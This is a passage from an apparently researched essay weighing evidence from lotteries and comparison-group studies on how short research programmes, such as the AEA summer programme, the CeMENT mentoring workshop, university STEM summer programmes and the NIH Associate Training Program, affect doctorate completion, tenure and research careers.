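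Directors could have avoided much of this uncertainty by holding a lottery. Becker and colleagues estimate that in a typical year there were at least two admissible applicants for every offer. The University of Chicago uses a lottery in a newer programme that encourages undergraduates from underrepresented backgrounds to study economics. According to *Expanding Diversity in Economics* (Buchsbaum, 2023), staff pick seven students a year directly and fill the remaining places by lottery from highly qualified applicants. With two years of applicants, the trial could reliably detect an effect of 18 points or more on graduate study in economics, so it would probably have detected effects like those in the AEA survey, but not one of 10 points. *Does Lowering Entry Costs to Economics for Underrepresented Students Affect Outcomes?* (Buchsbaum, Greenstone and Rostapshova, 2026) reports preliminary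 surveys of four cohorts, and the researchers are still enrolling students to increase the sample.

### Strong applicants or changeable ones

Directors of the AEA programme have disagreed about whom it is for. Some, especially in the early years, chose students from competitive colleges who already wanted to be economists, and aimed to get them into leading departments. Others preferred students from less competitive colleges, or with lower grades, who had not seriously considered a doctorate.

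Admitting strong applicants rather than less prepared ones raises the alumni success rate but reduces the programme's effect. In a hypothetical example, 60 per cent of strong applicants would complete a doctorate without the programme and 65 per cent with it. A director who admits 100 of them can report 65 alumni with doctorates, but that is only 5 more than without the programme. If the figures for less prepared applicants are 5 and 20 per cent, admitting 100 of them leads to only 20 doctorates, but 15 of those are due to the programme.

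Admitting strong students may still make sense, because a summer that gets someone into a better department may make them a better researcher. Eight weeks of teaching may also be too little to make a doctorate realistic for less prepared students, in which case the programme would change few of their careers.

The programme's history is only weak evidence on which approach works better. Leeds (1992), in *Who Benefits from Affirmative Action?*, describes taking over as managing director at Temple University in 1989 and shifting admissions towards students from poorer families and less prestigious colleges. Price sees no sign that the policy did harm and notes that Temple's alumni had earned more doctorates than any other host's, though Temple also taught the most students. Thirteen of its 137 students (9 per cent) had a doctorate by 2002, about the same share as at Northwestern (10 per cent)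 and Yale (11 per cent), whose alumni had had longer to finish. Leeds ran only the last two of Temple's five summers, so many of the 13 may have been admitted under the earlier policy. Becker and colleagues had too few respondents to estimate effects separately for different kinds of students.

The two levels introduced in 2001 let a director admit both kinds of student. In 2025, 15 students took the foundation level and 25 took the advanced one. Becker and Price (2010) found in *The AEA Summer Program* that students exposed to the two-year curriculum were more likely to apply to doctoral programmes. But the curriculum changed at the same time as the host, and students willing to give up a second summer were probably keener on economics to begin with.

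## Two short programmes tested with randomised trials or long follow-up

### Three summer programmes at one university

An elite technical university in the north-eastern United States chose students by lottery for three of its summer programmes, unlike the directors of the AEA's programme. Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, followed high-school students who applied in 2014, 2015 or 2016 to attend one of them in the summer before their final school year. More than 80 per cent of the students were black, Hispanic or Native American. A journal later published the trial as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (2026).

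The longer residential programme lasted six weeks. Students lived on campus and took a compressed version of the university's first-year curriculum, with courses in mathematics, physics, life sciences and humanities, plus an elective such as genomics. They also toured laboratories, visited companies and met admissions officers. The other residential programme lasted one week and offered a single engineering project course, with shorter versions of the tours, visits and meetings. The online programme ran for six months and included videos, discussion groups, engineering assignments and a five-day visit to campus.

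All three included some help with college applications. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *'From STEM to earn'* (2026), the six-week students had personal counselling, the one-week students attended information sessions and the online students could ask questions in a forum.

Each year staff cut more than 2,000 applicants down to between 600 and 750, and a committee rated those remaining on academic preparation and need. The top-rated applicants entered a lottery among the three programmes, because the university wanted them all to get a place. The rest entered a lottery between the online programme and no place. Over the three years, 231 students received offers for the six-week programme, 308 for the one-week programme and 472 for the online programme, while 1,073 received no offer.

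No lottery therefore compared the six-week or one-week programme directly with nothing. Cohodes and colleagues estimated those effects indirectly, using the online programme, which was in both lotteries. In effect, they added the advantage of a residential programme over the online one, measured among the top-rated applicants, to the advantage of the online programme over nothing, measured among the rest. This is valid only if the programmes would have helped both groups equally. Within each lottery, higher-rated students gained more on a few outcomes, but the pattern was not consistent.

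The table shows how students without a place fared and how many percentage points an offer added. The estimates come from the 2024 revision of the paper.

| Outcome | Rate without a place | Six weeks | One week | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entered any four-year college | 87.9% | +2.9 | +3.6 | +1.3 |
| Entered an elite college | 47.7% | +16.6 | +13.4 | +9.2 |
| Entered the host university | 5.7% | +16.7 | +5.9 | +3.8 |
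| Bachelor's degree within six years | 77.4% | +2.5 | +8.8 | +4.0 |
| STEM degree within six years | 52.0% | +11.5 | +11.5 | +2.8 |

Nearly nine in ten students would have gone to college anyway, so the programmes mainly changed which college they attended. By the fourth year, 78 per cent of students not offered a place were still at a four-year college, compared with an estimated 84 per cent of those offered the six-week programme, 89 per cent of those offered the one-week programme and 80 per cent of those offered the online programme. Only the one-week difference was statistically significant.

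The effects on STEM degrees are uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 24 percentage points for the six-week programme, from 1 to 22 for the one-week programme and from −2 to 7 for the online programme. *Residential versus Online?* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024) combined the two residential programmes and used only the direct lottery comparisons. A residential place raised the STEM degree rate by 8.9 points compared with an online place (interval about −1 to 19), and an online place raised it by 3 points compared with no place (about −1 to 7). Neither comparison rules out an effect of zero, so the case for a large effect on STEM degrees depends partly on adding the two estimates together. The evidence that the programmes moved students into elite colleges is stronger.

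The first version of the paper reported larger effects. Cohodes and colleagues had five-year results for only two of the three cohorts at that point, and estimated the effects on STEM degrees at 20 points for the six-week programme, 15 for the one-week programme and 5 for the online programme. Some of the later drop in these estimates may be due to students in the comparison group finishing in their sixth year, but estimates from the first cohorts of a small programme often change this much.

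In 2015 the six-week programme cost about $15,000 per student and each of the others about $2,000. Allowing for students who turned down their offers, each added STEM degree cost roughly $113,000 through the six-week programme and $15,000 through the one-week programme. The one-week figure is probably too low, because the shorter programmes relied on staff and facilities already paid for by the six-week programme. The samples are also so small that the true effects of the two programmes could easily differ by 10 points in either direction, so the results don't rule out a benefit from the five extra weeks.

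### Better colleges rather than more interest in science

Much of the gain came through college applications. About 32 per cent of the students without a place applied to the host university. An offer of a place raised that share by 46 percentage points for the six-week programme, 40 for the one-week programme and 35 for the online programme. In surveys, students offered a place also reported applying to more elite colleges elsewhere and were less likely to have applied to only one college.

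To estimate how much the choice of college mattered, Cohodes and colleagues assigned each student the usual graduation rate of the college they first attended. These rates predicted that the online programme would raise six-year graduation by 4.2 percentage points, and the actual increase was 4.0. The six-week programme raised graduation by about half as much as predicted, and the one-week programme raised it by more than predicted.

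The programmes did not make students more interested in science either. At the end of the summer, 93 per cent of students planned to take a STEM subject, whether or not they had been offered a place. By college the figure had fallen to about 83 per cent in both groups. Students with offers were more likely to carry out the plan, probably in part because they attended colleges where more students graduate.

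Some of the benefit at the host university may have come from its admissions office recognising the programme on applications. Among students who applied there, those from the six-week programme were about 10 percentage points more likely to be admitted, even compared with applicants who had attended a STEM summer programme elsewhere. A fellowship whose organisers have no influence over the next institution would not have this advantage.

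Nobody has shown that these students became researchers. The follow-up ends six years after high school, when most participants were about 24, and most of the added degrees were in engineering, which many people study without intending to do research. The students also had near-perfect school grades and mathematics scores two standard deviations above the national average. Cohodes and colleagues warn that the same programmes might do little for less prepared students.

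### A two-day workshop for assistant professors

The other trial involved people much later in their careers. In American universities, an assistant professor typically has about six years to build a research record before the department decides whether to grant tenure, a permanent post. Those who don't get it usually have to leave. The American Economic Association's committee on women in the profession set up a mentoring programme called CeMENT for women economists approaching this decision, and assigned places by lottery.

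The two-day workshop took place alongside the AEA's annual meeting. Participants joined groups of four or five with one or two senior economists from their research area. Each woman sent the others a paper or grant proposal beforehand and received about an hour of comments on it. Panels of mentors also discussed publishing, grants, teaching, tenure and work-life balance. Many participants stayed in touch afterwards.

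*Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) compared 126 women who won a place at the 2004, 2006 or 2008 workshop with 91 who lost the draw. The women had finished their doctorates three years earlier on average. The researchers took publications and grants from the women's CVs, and searched public databases when they could not find a current CV, so the results did not depend on who answered a survey.

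Five-year results were available only for the 79 women in the 2004 lottery. Participants had about three more publications than the comparison group and were 25 percentage points more likely to have published in one of four leading journals. Measuring only what changed after the workshop gives slightly smaller gains of 2.4 publications and 23 percentage points. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.3 to 4.5 publications and 5 to 40 percentage points. Participants also won more federal grants, but that difference could be due to chance.

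The gains grew over time. In the 2004 group, the gap in the share with a paper in a leading journal was 4 percentage points after one year, 14 after three and 23 after five. One would expect this pattern if the workshop improved papers that then took years to publish. If the lottery had happened to pick stronger researchers, a larger gap should have appeared sooner.

The 2006 lottery apparently picked stronger researchers, since by chance every applicant from a top-ten department got a place. When Blau and colleagues combined the 2004 and 2006 groups, participants were 20 percentage points more likely to have a paper in a leading journal after three years, but the difference fell to 9 points after adjusting for the women's earlier jobs and publications. A lottery with only 66 people can still produce very unequal groups, so it is worth recording applicants' achievements beforehand.

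Blau and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. Ten years later, *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) reported that women who won a place were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at an institution ranked among the world's top 30 or 50 in economics. This is among the best evidence that a very short programme can affect whether people remain in academic research.

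The trial is weaker evidence of how large the effect is. With the 126 participants and 91 controls from the first three workshops, a difference between two rates near 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Including women from later workshops narrows the margin, but it means waiting longer to see whether they get tenure. In trials this small, statistically significant estimates also tend to be too large.

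The tenure result does not directly measure how many researchers the programme added either. A woman who gets tenure at a top-50 department might otherwise have got it at a lower-ranked one, and she would have been a researcher in both cases. The result on staying in academia is closer to a measure of persistence, though it does not count research done outside universities.

### A mentoring scheme without a lottery

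The AEA encourages its former summer students to join the AEA Mentoring Program, which is for doctoral students and recent graduates from minority groups. Since the mid-1990s, the programme has matched them with established economists, paid for some research and travel, and brought them together at a summer conference. This support can last much longer than a workshop. The programme has generally accepted everyone eligible, so there are no rejected applicants to compare participants with.

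Antman and colleagues had to build a comparison group from public records. They started with 150 members of the scheme who finished doctorates between 2005 and 2022. They then used a dissertation database to find 2,452 other economists from the same years who were probably black or Hispanic, according to a computer program that classified their names. From both groups, they kept only people who had a Google Scholar profile, which lists a researcher's publications, and a degree from a ranked American institution. That left 51 members and 87 others.

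Antman and colleagues adjusted for sex, race, year of doctorate and the rank of each person's universities, and found the following differences:

| Outcome | Comparison group | Difference for members |
|---|---|---|
| Works in academia | 83% | +11 points |
| Holds a tenured or tenure-track post | 54% | +20 points |
| Holds a tenured post | 30% | +14 points |
| Holds a tenured post (doctorate by 2016) | 48% | +25 points |

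The difference in the share holding tenured or tenure-track posts has a confidence interval of about 1 to 38 percentage points, and the difference in the share working in academia could be due to chance. Members did not have noticeably more papers or citations than the others.

These differences are as large as many effects in the CeMENT trial, but they are much weaker evidence that the programme had an effect. People who join a mentoring scheme for academic economists presumably want academic careers more than the average graduate does, and the public records do not measure this. If members differed mainly in what they wanted, we would expect them to hold more professorships without publishing more, which is the pattern Antman and colleagues found. Better job-market advice could produce the same pattern.

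The sample has other problems. Software that guesses race from names misses many black and Hispanic economists, and an American undergraduate degree is only a rough sign of being a citizen or permanent resident, as members must be. The sample also includes only economists with a Google Scholar profile, which members were considerably more likely to have. If economists without one have mostly left research, excluding them removes more of those who left from the comparison group than from the scheme, which would make the measured effect too small. But the profile requirement could bias the result in other ways too, and the net effect of these biases is unknown. Two of the four researchers had also helped to direct the scheme.

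Antman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They doubt that a lottery would be practical, because few people are eligible and the aim is to help as many as possible, but they suggest that the scheme at least identify a comparison group at the outset and follow both groups. This would remove the dependence on names and online profiles, but it would not show who would have sought an academic career without a mentor.

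### Timing before a career decision

A programme lasting days or weeks seems able to change a career when it comes shortly before a decision that is hard to reverse. The high-school students were a few months from applying to college, and the programme only had to change where they applied. Students who added an elite university to their list and got in then spent several years at a place with better resources and a higher graduation rate. Cohodes told the Ford School of Public Policy that "when we intervene matters", and argued that programmes for people already in college come too late to change who is there.

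Tenure is similar because a small difference in someone's record can decide whether they get a permanent post or have to leave. Two more papers could be enough for an assistant professor with a borderline case, but might make little difference to a professor who already has tenure. The AEA's undergraduate summer programme also comes shortly before students choose whether to apply for a doctorate, and it appears to have worked by getting more of them to start one.

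People need help early enough to use it. A student can add a university to an application within weeks, but an economics paper may take years to write and publish. CeMENT participants were hardly ahead after one year, so the same workshop held a year before the tenure decision might have achieved very little. A fellowship meant to lead to a doctorate is probably most useful before applications are due, while there is still time to get a reference or finish a piece of work.

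This explanation fits the results, but neither trial tested it. Everyone in the high-school trial attended at the same point in their education, and CeMENT did not assign some women to an earlier workshop and others to a later one. A university could test it by giving every eligible applicant a place and using the lottery to decide whether each person attends before or after the decision.

Some of these gains may also have come at other people's expense, because places at elite colleges and tenured posts in leading economics departments are limited. Neither trial followed the people who may have lost out.

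### Learning to do research

Neither trial shows that a few weeks can teach someone to do research. In the high-school programmes, students took courses and completed engineering projects, and even their gains in knowledge seem to have been small. Cohodes and colleagues asked a calculus question that autumn, and students with offers did only slightly better than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The programmes had no clear effect on confidence, though students did report better study habits. These survey answers are less reliable than the college records, because 85 to 90 per cent of students with offers replied but only 65 per cent of those without.

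CeMENT did measure research output, but its participants were already researchers. They had spent years on a doctorate, most worked in departments that awarded doctorates, and they had published almost three papers on average before the workshop. Two days of comments and advice may have helped them finish papers, choose better journals or find colleagues to read their drafts. A newcomer without a doctorate would first have to learn how to choose a question, carry out a study and recognise when a result is wrong.

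## Young doctors at the National Institutes of Health during the Vietnam War

The Associate Training Program of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave young doctors two or three years of supervised research at its campus in Bethesda, Maryland. Most had done little research before, so unlike the economists in CeMENT, they had to learn how. Evaluators have followed the programme's applicants to or near the end of their careers, which nobody has done for REU or the AEA's summer students.

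The programme began in 1953 with about 15 doctors and peaked at 229 in 1973. Doctors usually arrived after a year or two of hospital training and stayed for two years, with the option of a third. Research associates spent most of their time in the laboratory, clinical associates also treated patients in the NIH's own hospital, and staff associates learned research administration as well. The NIH ran evening courses in basic science. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked there, thought associates should choose their own problems instead of being "servants" in a senior scientist's research.

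Associates became officers of the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service. This mattered because Congress had changed the law in 1950 to let the armed forces draft doctors specifically. By the late 1960s they were taking about 6,000 of the roughly 9,000 doctors who graduated each year, while the Public Health Service had room for about 700 doctors, dentists and other health workers. Former associates later called themselves the "Yellow Berets", an ironic reference to the army's Green Berets.

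### Applicants who had not planned to do research

The draft gave doctors a reason to apply even if they had little interest in research. Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, estimate that about 21 per cent of eligible medical students applied in 1963. Anecdotal accounts put the share close to 80 per cent in 1971, though no records survive to confirm this. The draft ended in 1973, and the NIH could not fill its places the following year.

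Anthony Fauci, an associate who later directed the NIH's infectious disease institute, recalled going to the NIH "because I didn't have any choice". He thought that without the programme he would have served in the navy and then practised medicine in Manhattan. If many applicants were like Fauci, the programme's unsuccessful applicants are a better guide to what associates would have done without it than unsuccessful applicants to an ordinary fellowship, who may all be keen on research.

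The draft affected only who applied, and the NIH still chose whom to admit. The draft lotteries held from 1969, which called men up by birthday, do not provide a natural experiment, because doctors had already used student deferments and were in effect outside the lottery. Azoulay and colleagues checked the birthdays of 1,898 applicants and found that those whose lottery numbers were called were no more likely to join the programme.

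The applicants also differed from typical young doctors. They came from medical schools with more research funding and had published 0.9 papers on average, compared with 0.3 for a sample of other graduates, although more than half of the applicants had published nothing. A doctor who only wanted to stay out of Vietnam could also have applied to other branches of the Public Health Service, such as the Indian Health Service, so those who chose the NIH probably had at least some interest in research or in the NIH's prestige.

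### Finding and reweighting a comparison group

Medical students applied in their last year, about two years before they would start. Staff screened them on grades, references, publications and plans for hospital training, then invited a small number to Bethesda, where each tried to find a laboratory and a mentor. In 1963, the only year for which the total is known, the NIH took 53 of 1,464 applicants, or fewer than 4 per cent.

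An earlier study by Khot and colleagues compared associates with a random sample of medical school faculty and found that the associates were twice as likely to become head of a department. The study could not show whether the programme led doctors into academic medicine, because everyone in the comparison group already worked in it. Researchers believed that the NIH had destroyed its records of unsuccessful applicants. But in 2015 Barbara Harkins, the NIH's archivist, found boxes of index cards for people who had reached the interview stage but not joined the programme.

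Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to study 3,075 men interviewed between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. They left out 33 women and 22 graduates of foreign medical schools, whose reasons for applying may have differed. They traced each man's career through medical licences, CVs, obituaries and other records, and lost track of only 13 people. Such complete tracking avoids the problem with the AEA survey, in which economists may have been more likely than others to reply.

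The men who attended had stronger records, so Azoulay and colleagues reweighted both groups to make them similar. They estimated each man's probability of attending from his publications, medical school, internship hospital, honours, year of graduation and other recorded traits. They then weighted each man who attended in proportion to 1 divided by that probability, and each man who did not attend in proportion to 1 divided by the probability of not attending. For example, a man who did not attend despite an 80 per cent chance of attending would count five times (1 ÷ 0.2), because he resembles the typical man who did. A man who did not attend and had a 20 per cent chance of attending would count 1.25 times (1 ÷ 0.8).

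| Trait at application | Did not attend | Attended | Did not attend, reweighted | Attended, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of publications | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Member of the medical honour society | 25.7% | 38.3% | 30.5% | 32.8% |
| Attended Harvard Medical School | 7.5% | 14.2% | 10.1% | 12.1% |
| Held a PhD | 1.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Average number of NIH institutes applied to | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

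Among men who applied between 1965 and 1969, 959 attended and only 78 did not, and reweighting cannot make up for so small a comparison group. The comparison is much better for those who applied between 1970 and 1972, of whom 690 attended and 880 did not. The surviving records also do not show who received an offer, so some of the comparison group may have turned down a place because they were less interested in research.

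### Entering research and staying there

The table shows the share of men in each kind of work at the start and end of their careers after training. The last column, from the 2021 revision of the paper, gives the difference after reweighting. The paper appeared in the journal *Research Policy* the same year. Clinical practice includes doctors at medical schools whose jobs did not involve research.

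| Outcome | Did not attend | Attended | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job in research | 46% | 69% | +17 points |
| Last job in research | 30% | 52% | +19 points |
| First job in clinical practice | 54% | 30% | −17 points |
| Last job in clinical practice | 66% | 44% | −19 points |

The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 13 to 21 percentage points for having a first job in research and 13 to 25 for having a last job in research. Both intervals are much narrower than those for the AEA programme or the high-school trial because the sample is much larger.

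The paper's summary describes participants as "twice as likely" to choose a research post, but this refers to the odds. When the share of people in research rises from 50 to 67 per cent, the odds double, but the share grows by only a third.

The share of associates in research posts fell from 69 to 52 per cent over their careers, a drop of about a quarter. In the comparison group, who did not attend, it fell from 46 to 30 per cent, or about a third. If associates had left at the comparison group's rate, 45 per cent of them would have finished in research, still 15 points more than the comparison group. About 70 per cent of the unadjusted 22-point gap at the end of their careers therefore came from getting more men into research at the start, and the rest from keeping more of them there.

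For the men who attended, the estimated effects are slightly smaller, at about 15 percentage points for a first job in research and 17.5 for a last one. By these estimates, 54 per cent of them would at least have started out in research without the programme, and 34 per cent would have finished there. Azoulay and colleagues, whose figures these are, nonetheless present the programme as proof that training can turn people who mostly would not have had scientific careers into leading researchers.

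Still, 17.5 per cent of 1,929 men is about 340 added researchers, counting only those who were still in research in their last job. That is one added researcher for every three associates who finished their careers in research. The NIH has not disclosed what the programme cost, but Azoulay and colleagues suggest $100,000 a year per associate in 2019 dollars. Associates stayed about 2.3 years on average, so that comes to $230,000 per associate and roughly $1.3 million per added researcher. The true extra cost was probably lower, because associates did research and treated patients during those years, and the comparison group's training also cost money.

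### Publications, grants and the next generation

Associates also produced more research over their careers, which could be partly because more of them held research jobs. To account for this, Azoulay and colleagues added a second set of weights to estimate how the two groups would have compared if nobody had left research straight after training.

| Average over the career after training | Did not attend | Attended | Increase before reweighting | Increase after reweighting |
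|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publications | 37 | 78 | 92% | 64% |
| Citations | 1,988 | 5,131 | 132% | 78% |
| NIH grants (2015 dollars) | $4.5 million | $12.4 million | 156% | 85% |
| Trainees who later won a major NIH grant | 0.21 | 0.76 | 141% | 62% |

Weighting only for selection into the programme gives increases of 69 per cent in publications and 93 per cent in citations. These figures are closer to the programme's total effect on output, because that effect includes getting people to stay in research.

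The results on trainees are less certain. Azoulay and colleagues counted someone as a former applicant's trainee if, around the time of their highest degree, they were first author of a paper with the applicant as last author. In biomedicine, the last author is usually the head of the laboratory. They then checked which trainees won an R01, the standard NIH grant for an independent research project. The confidence interval for the increase runs from about 6 to 147 per cent. When they used a simpler model to calculate the weights, the increase fell to 35 per cent and could have been due to chance. The programme plausibly helped produce a second generation of researchers, but the size of that effect is unclear.

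A few exceptionally successful scientists helped raise the associates' averages. Seven associates won a Nobel Prize and 32 became investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a wealthy research charity, whereas nobody in the comparison group did either. Azoulay and colleagues also counted membership of a national academy and a prestigious NIH award, and found that about 7.7 per cent of associates received at least one of the four honours, against 2.2 per cent of the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 2.5 percentage points, less than half the original gap.

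### A lasting research style

Associates often worked on questions raised by their patients. Joseph Goldstein and Michael Brown saw patients at the NIH hospital who had inherited very high cholesterol. They later traced the disease to a lack of the receptors that remove cholesterol from the blood, work that won them a Nobel Prize and contributed to the development of statins. The hospital's layout encouraged this kind of research by placing laboratories next to the wards on each floor. At Cornell, by contrast, Fauci recalled that doctors had little time to think about why a patient had become ill.

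To see whether the associates kept this style, Azoulay and colleagues classified the associates' later papers by the subject headings that librarians assign in PubMed, a database of medical research. They counted a paper as translational, meaning that it links laboratory and bedside, if it had headings for both a disease and a laboratory topic, such as a model organism or a molecular technique. Basic science papers had a laboratory heading but no disease heading. Clinical trials were a separate category, and other clinical papers had a disease heading but no laboratory heading.

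| Type of paper | Average share of output: did not attend | Average share of output: attended | Adjusted increase in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 11% | 20% | 120% |
| Translational | 21% | 27% | 54% |
| Clinical trials | 10% | 11% | 54% |
| Other clinical | 47% | 34% | 12% (could be due to chance) |
| All papers | | | 48% |

These figures cover the 2,584 men who published at least one paper after training. They show a lasting shift towards the laboratory, with the largest change in basic science, but less evidence of a specifically translational style than the paper's summary suggests. Translational papers increased by 54 per cent and total output by 48 per cent, so the translational share hardly changed after adjustment.

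Some other measures do suggest a link between laboratory research and patient care. Associates published about twice as many papers in six journals known for translational research, 58 per cent more translational papers that clinical trials later cited, and 77 per cent more papers cited in patents. But several of the six journals are prestigious, so publishing in them may partly reflect the quality of the work.

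The shift began during training, when associates published about two and a half times as many basic science papers as the comparison group. That is unsurprising for people working in NIH laboratories, but the difference lasted after they moved to other institutions. Azoulay and colleagues call this imprinting, meaning that people pick up skills and ways of working at an impressionable stage and keep them when their surroundings change. They argue that selection alone is an unlikely explanation, because interviewers could hardly have recognised a talent for translational research in someone who had barely done any. But interviewers could more easily have recognised an interest in laboratory work, which could explain some of the increase in basic science.

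### What the interviewers could see

The comparison assumes that selection was more or less random among men with similar recorded traits. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that interviewers may have noticed something missing from the records, but doubt that interviewers could identify future scientists. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose associates and later directed the NIH, called the task "extremely difficult" because few applicants had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place mainly because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

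Research on interviews partly supports this view. In 1979 Texas legislators forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 students it had rejected after interview, and those students did about as well as their classmates. But this tested how well interviews predict success in medical training, not in research. NBER's *Early Experience with Intensive Research Has Long-Lasting Effects* (2019), a summary by the organisation that issued the working paper, goes further and attributes the final decisions more to the unpredictability of interviews than to hidden signs of research ability.

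That seems too confident, because even among men who had passed the first screen, those with at least two publications were 20 per cent more likely to get a place than those with none. Staff were therefore still choosing partly on research promise. The NIH had also asked for references and full transcripts, though most of these records no longer exist. As with REU, staff could have picked men with strong letters even if they learned nothing from the interview.

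How much this matters depends on how strongly the hidden traits affected careers. Suppose some applicants were so keen on research that they were 40 percentage points more likely to take a research job than others with the same records. These men could explain the whole 17-point difference in first jobs only if they were about 42 points more common among those who attended, for example 70 per cent of those who attended and 28 per cent of those who did not. Staff would have needed to be very good at spotting them to create a gap that large.

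Azoulay and colleagues ran this check formally for research output. Selection on unrecorded traits would have to be about 1.7 times as strong as selection on recorded ones to explain the whole increase in publications, and 1.5 times as strong to explain the increase in grants. Among the 1,837 men with no publications when they applied, associates from top-ten medical schools published 170 per cent more than the comparison group, and associates from other schools published 68 per cent more. The results therefore do not depend on men who had already published.

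Selection on hidden traits therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the difference between the groups. The comparison gives stronger evidence of a lasting programme effect than the REU studies do, but weaker evidence than a lottery would have given.

### Unusual mentors, money and peers

Most of the comparison group trained elsewhere, many of them in research at universities or teaching hospitals, and only one man in the whole sample appears to have served in Vietnam. Associates spent only about six months longer in training overall than the comparison group. The study therefore mainly compares the NIH with ordinary medical and research training, not research training with none. When Azoulay and colleagues dropped the 218 men in the comparison group who had the least exposure to research, associates still published 48 per cent more than the remaining men in that group.

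Few places could have offered the same training. NIH scientists had little teaching or administration to do and did not have to compete for outside grants. Vincent DeVita, who later held a leadership post at Yale, had planned to stay at the university for a fellowship but decided to return to the NIH because its cancer research was much more advanced. The draft also gave the associates talented peers. Harry Kimball, another former associate, said that it "concentrated a number of brilliant minds at one institution". Copying the programme's timetable would not by itself give a fellowship such mentors or peers.

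The study cannot show which of these advantages mattered most. Papers written with fellow trainees made up about 12 per cent of associates' later output, compared with 13 per cent in the comparison group, so lasting collaborations formed at the NIH seem an unlikely explanation. Associates could still have learned from their peers or worked harder because of them. Azoulay and colleagues think that skills must have played a meaningful part, because a prestigious name on a CV would not explain why associates did a different kind of research.

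The advantage in publications shrank as the war ended. Associates who applied between 1970 and 1972 published 77 per cent more than the comparison group, but those who applied between 1973 and 1975 published only 15 per cent more, a difference that could be due to chance. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason is that good research training had become easier to find elsewhere. Kelly (2024), in *Replenishing the physician-scientist pipeline in the post–late bloomer era*, credits James Shannon, director of the NIH from 1955 to 1968, with several new schemes to train doctors in science, including one that supports combined medical degrees and doctorates at universities across the country.

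Another possible reason is that once the draft no longer pushed doctors to apply, most of the remaining applicants would have done research anyway. However, the effect on entering research fell much less, from 17 points to 13.5, which does not fit this explanation well.

Associates also entered a growing job market. The number of faculty at American medical schools more than doubled between 1975 and 2005, so a doctor who wanted to stay in research had a better chance of finding a post than the theoretical physicists whom Sidelmann and Grimstrup studied. The same training might have produced fewer lasting researchers in a field that was not growing.

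### Two years, not twelve weeks

NBER suggests cautiously that "short, intensive programs" like this one could draw young people into research for the long term. This program was short compared with a career, but it lasted two to three years, which is about 9 to 13 times as long as a twelve-week fellowship and closer to an NIH postdoctoral award. Associates had time to learn a technique, see an experiment fail, start again and publish. They wrote six papers on average over their whole training, while finishing even one would be a good result for many twelve-week fellows.

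Longer stays seem to have been associated with more publications, though not with staying in research. Compared with men who did not attend, associates who stayed for two years published 49 per cent more over their careers, and those who stayed for three or more published 106 per cent more. The draft *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) reports that two years raised the chance of a first job in research by 15 percentage points and three years raised it by 23. For the last job, the effects were almost the same, at 21 and 22 points.

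Part of the difference in output surely reflects selection, since by the end of two years mentors knew which associates were worth keeping and the associates knew whether they liked research. Only 12 men left after a year or less, and the estimates for them are too imprecise to show whether a shorter stay had any effect. The programme is good evidence that long, intense research training early in a career can change what people do for decades, but it provides almost no evidence about the effects of twelve weeks of training.

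## Short courses and training booms in fields that grew fast

The NIH associates trained for two or three years and then entered a large field that was still hiring. Molecular biology and behavioural economics were tiny by comparison when they began to recruit, and some early researchers in both fields entered through courses lasting three weeks or less. American universities spent years training physicists for jobs that disappeared around 1970, and biomedical research had a milder version of the same problem after 2003.

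### The phage course at Cold Spring Harbor

Bacteriophages (phages) are viruses that infect bacteria. One phage can produce about 200 copies of itself in half an hour, which makes phages convenient for studying how genes are copied. In 1940 hardly anyone used them for this. The biologist Salvador Luria thought that he and Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology, were probably the only two people who saw phages as a way into molecular biology (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993).

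In 1945 Delbrück began teaching a summer course on phages at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory on Long Island, New York. The course ran every year until 1970. The first one lasted three weeks and alternated nine half-days of experiments with nine half-days of discussion (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, 1945). Applicants took a test on basic calculus, exponential functions, and multiplying and dividing large numbers.

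The students learned to count phages by diluting a sample, spreading it over a layer of bacteria and counting the clear spots where the phages had killed the bacteria. They also isolated mutant bacteria that resisted infection, measured how long a phage takes to multiply inside a bacterium, and estimated how many new phages each bacterium releases. Delbrück had planned these experiments, so the course was closer to technical training than to a research fellowship. But several students stayed longer that summer and did small research projects.

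Most of the early students were already scientists. Four of the six who enrolled in 1945 had doctorates, and one of them was a professor of bacteriology. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1947) lists 15 students in the third year, nine of them with doctorates. They included the well-known physicist Leo Szilard, who spent part of that summer crossing two phages with another student, Aaron Novick. The course gave people who were already researchers the techniques to change subject.

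Delbrück also made it easier for phage researchers to use each other's results. Until 1944 most of them worked on phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves, so their findings were hard to compare. Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which they concentrated on seven phages that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. The treaty came before the course, but teaching newcomers common techniques every summer probably helped keep the field's work comparable. In *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics*, Maloy (2024) credits the course, its successors and their printed manuals with spreading new methods to laboratories around the world. Counts of alumni careers would miss this benefit, because many people who used the methods never took the course.

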